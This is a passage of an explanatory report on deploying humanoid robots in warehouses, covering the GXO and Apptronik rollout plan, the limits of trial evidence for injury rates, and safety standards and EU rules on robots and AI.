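In November 2026, GXO, which already uses Digit, and the robot maker Apptronik announced a plan that partly resembles such a rule. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that they will test Apptronik's Apollo in working warehouses from 2027, on jobs such as picking, packing and moving totes. They will judge each use separately against agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations. If the robots meet the targets, the companies intend to deploy up to 1,000 over four years, starting in North America in late 2027.

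GXO can draw on more than 45 humanoid pilots, according to *GXO Doubles Down On Humanoids* (Koetsier, 2026). Judging each use separately is sensible, since a robot that is ready to move totes may not be ready to pack. But the announcement doesn't give the targets, or any conditions for withdrawing robots later or retesting them after an update.

In the one published result, Apollo reached 96% of the human baseline in tests of warehouse jobs such as assembling kits of parts (商傳媒, *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人*, 2026). That figure measures efficiency and doesn't show how often a person helped or what went wrong.

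Whether a trial provides enough evidence also depends on the size of the fleet that will follow. Ten robots that work 16 hours a day for 300 days log 48,000 hours. If they injure nobody, the upper limit on the injury rate is one in 16,000 hours. A thousand robots on the same schedule would work 4.8 million hours a year, and at that limit they would injure 300 people. The true rate would probably be far lower, but the trial alone couldn't show that.

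The robot is also changing in GXO's work with Digit. EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026) reports that the two new sites will probably start with Digit 4 and later move to Digit 5. Digit 4's record of falls and dropped totes at those sites will be only indirect evidence about Digit 5, which has a different body.

### What standards and law require

None of the standards discussed here gives a failure rate at which the operator may leave. They deal mainly with keeping people safe when the robot fails.

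A new edition of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, came out in 2025. The first part covers the robot, and the second covers its integration into a workplace. Humanoid Liability, a website about legal risk, reports that the second part now includes the earlier technical guidance on robots that work close to people, and uses the term "collaborative applications" instead of "collaborative robots". The change makes sense because an arm's safety depends on its task, and one that is safe holding a sponge may be dangerous holding a knife.

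One established protection is to keep enough distance for the robot to stop before a person reaches it. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* gives an example with a person walking at 1.6 metres per second and a robot moving at 1 metre per second. If the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react, the required distance is 1.9 metres, and every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres. If the robot relies on a learned model to detect people, a slower new version could make a safe layout unsafe even if it makes no new detection errors.

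ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around, according to a proposal for a new standard that the British trade association MTA published. That proposal led to ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under review, which is an early stage. Humanoid Liability estimates publication in 2027. A second part, on how companies use these robots, is to follow.

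The draft applies only to workplaces closed to the public. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled solely by an operator, so a humanoid might come under the standard only when its developer gives the policy some control over its walking. Robots in homes fall under a different standard, ISO 13482 for service robots, and a revised version was awaiting final approval in June.

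UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 for products such as driverless cars, comes closest to addressing when the human can be removed. It calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It leaves the developer to justify the acceptable level of risk. A staged rule like the one above could form part of a safety case, but the developer would also have to defend the numbers in it.

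The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that high-risk machinery may need an outside assessment, while manufacturers can assess lower-risk machines themselves. Eurogip, a French workplace safety organisation, gives a vision system that detects people and an automatic anti-collision device as examples of AI that affects safety.

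*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a European Union law of July 2026, changed how these rules fit with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Machinery makers will get most of their AI requirements through the Machinery Regulation, so that they don't have to follow two overlapping sets. The European Commission still has to write these requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Under the law, AI has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A model that stops a robot arm when someone comes near would qualify, but a policy that only packs boxes probably wouldn't.

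Intertek, a testing company, warns that updating a machine with new software or AI may affect whether it still complies with these rules. The requirements due by 2028 must also reflect the AI Act's provisions on human oversight, so the maker of a high-risk system may have to show that people can still supervise it and step in, even if no operator normally does.
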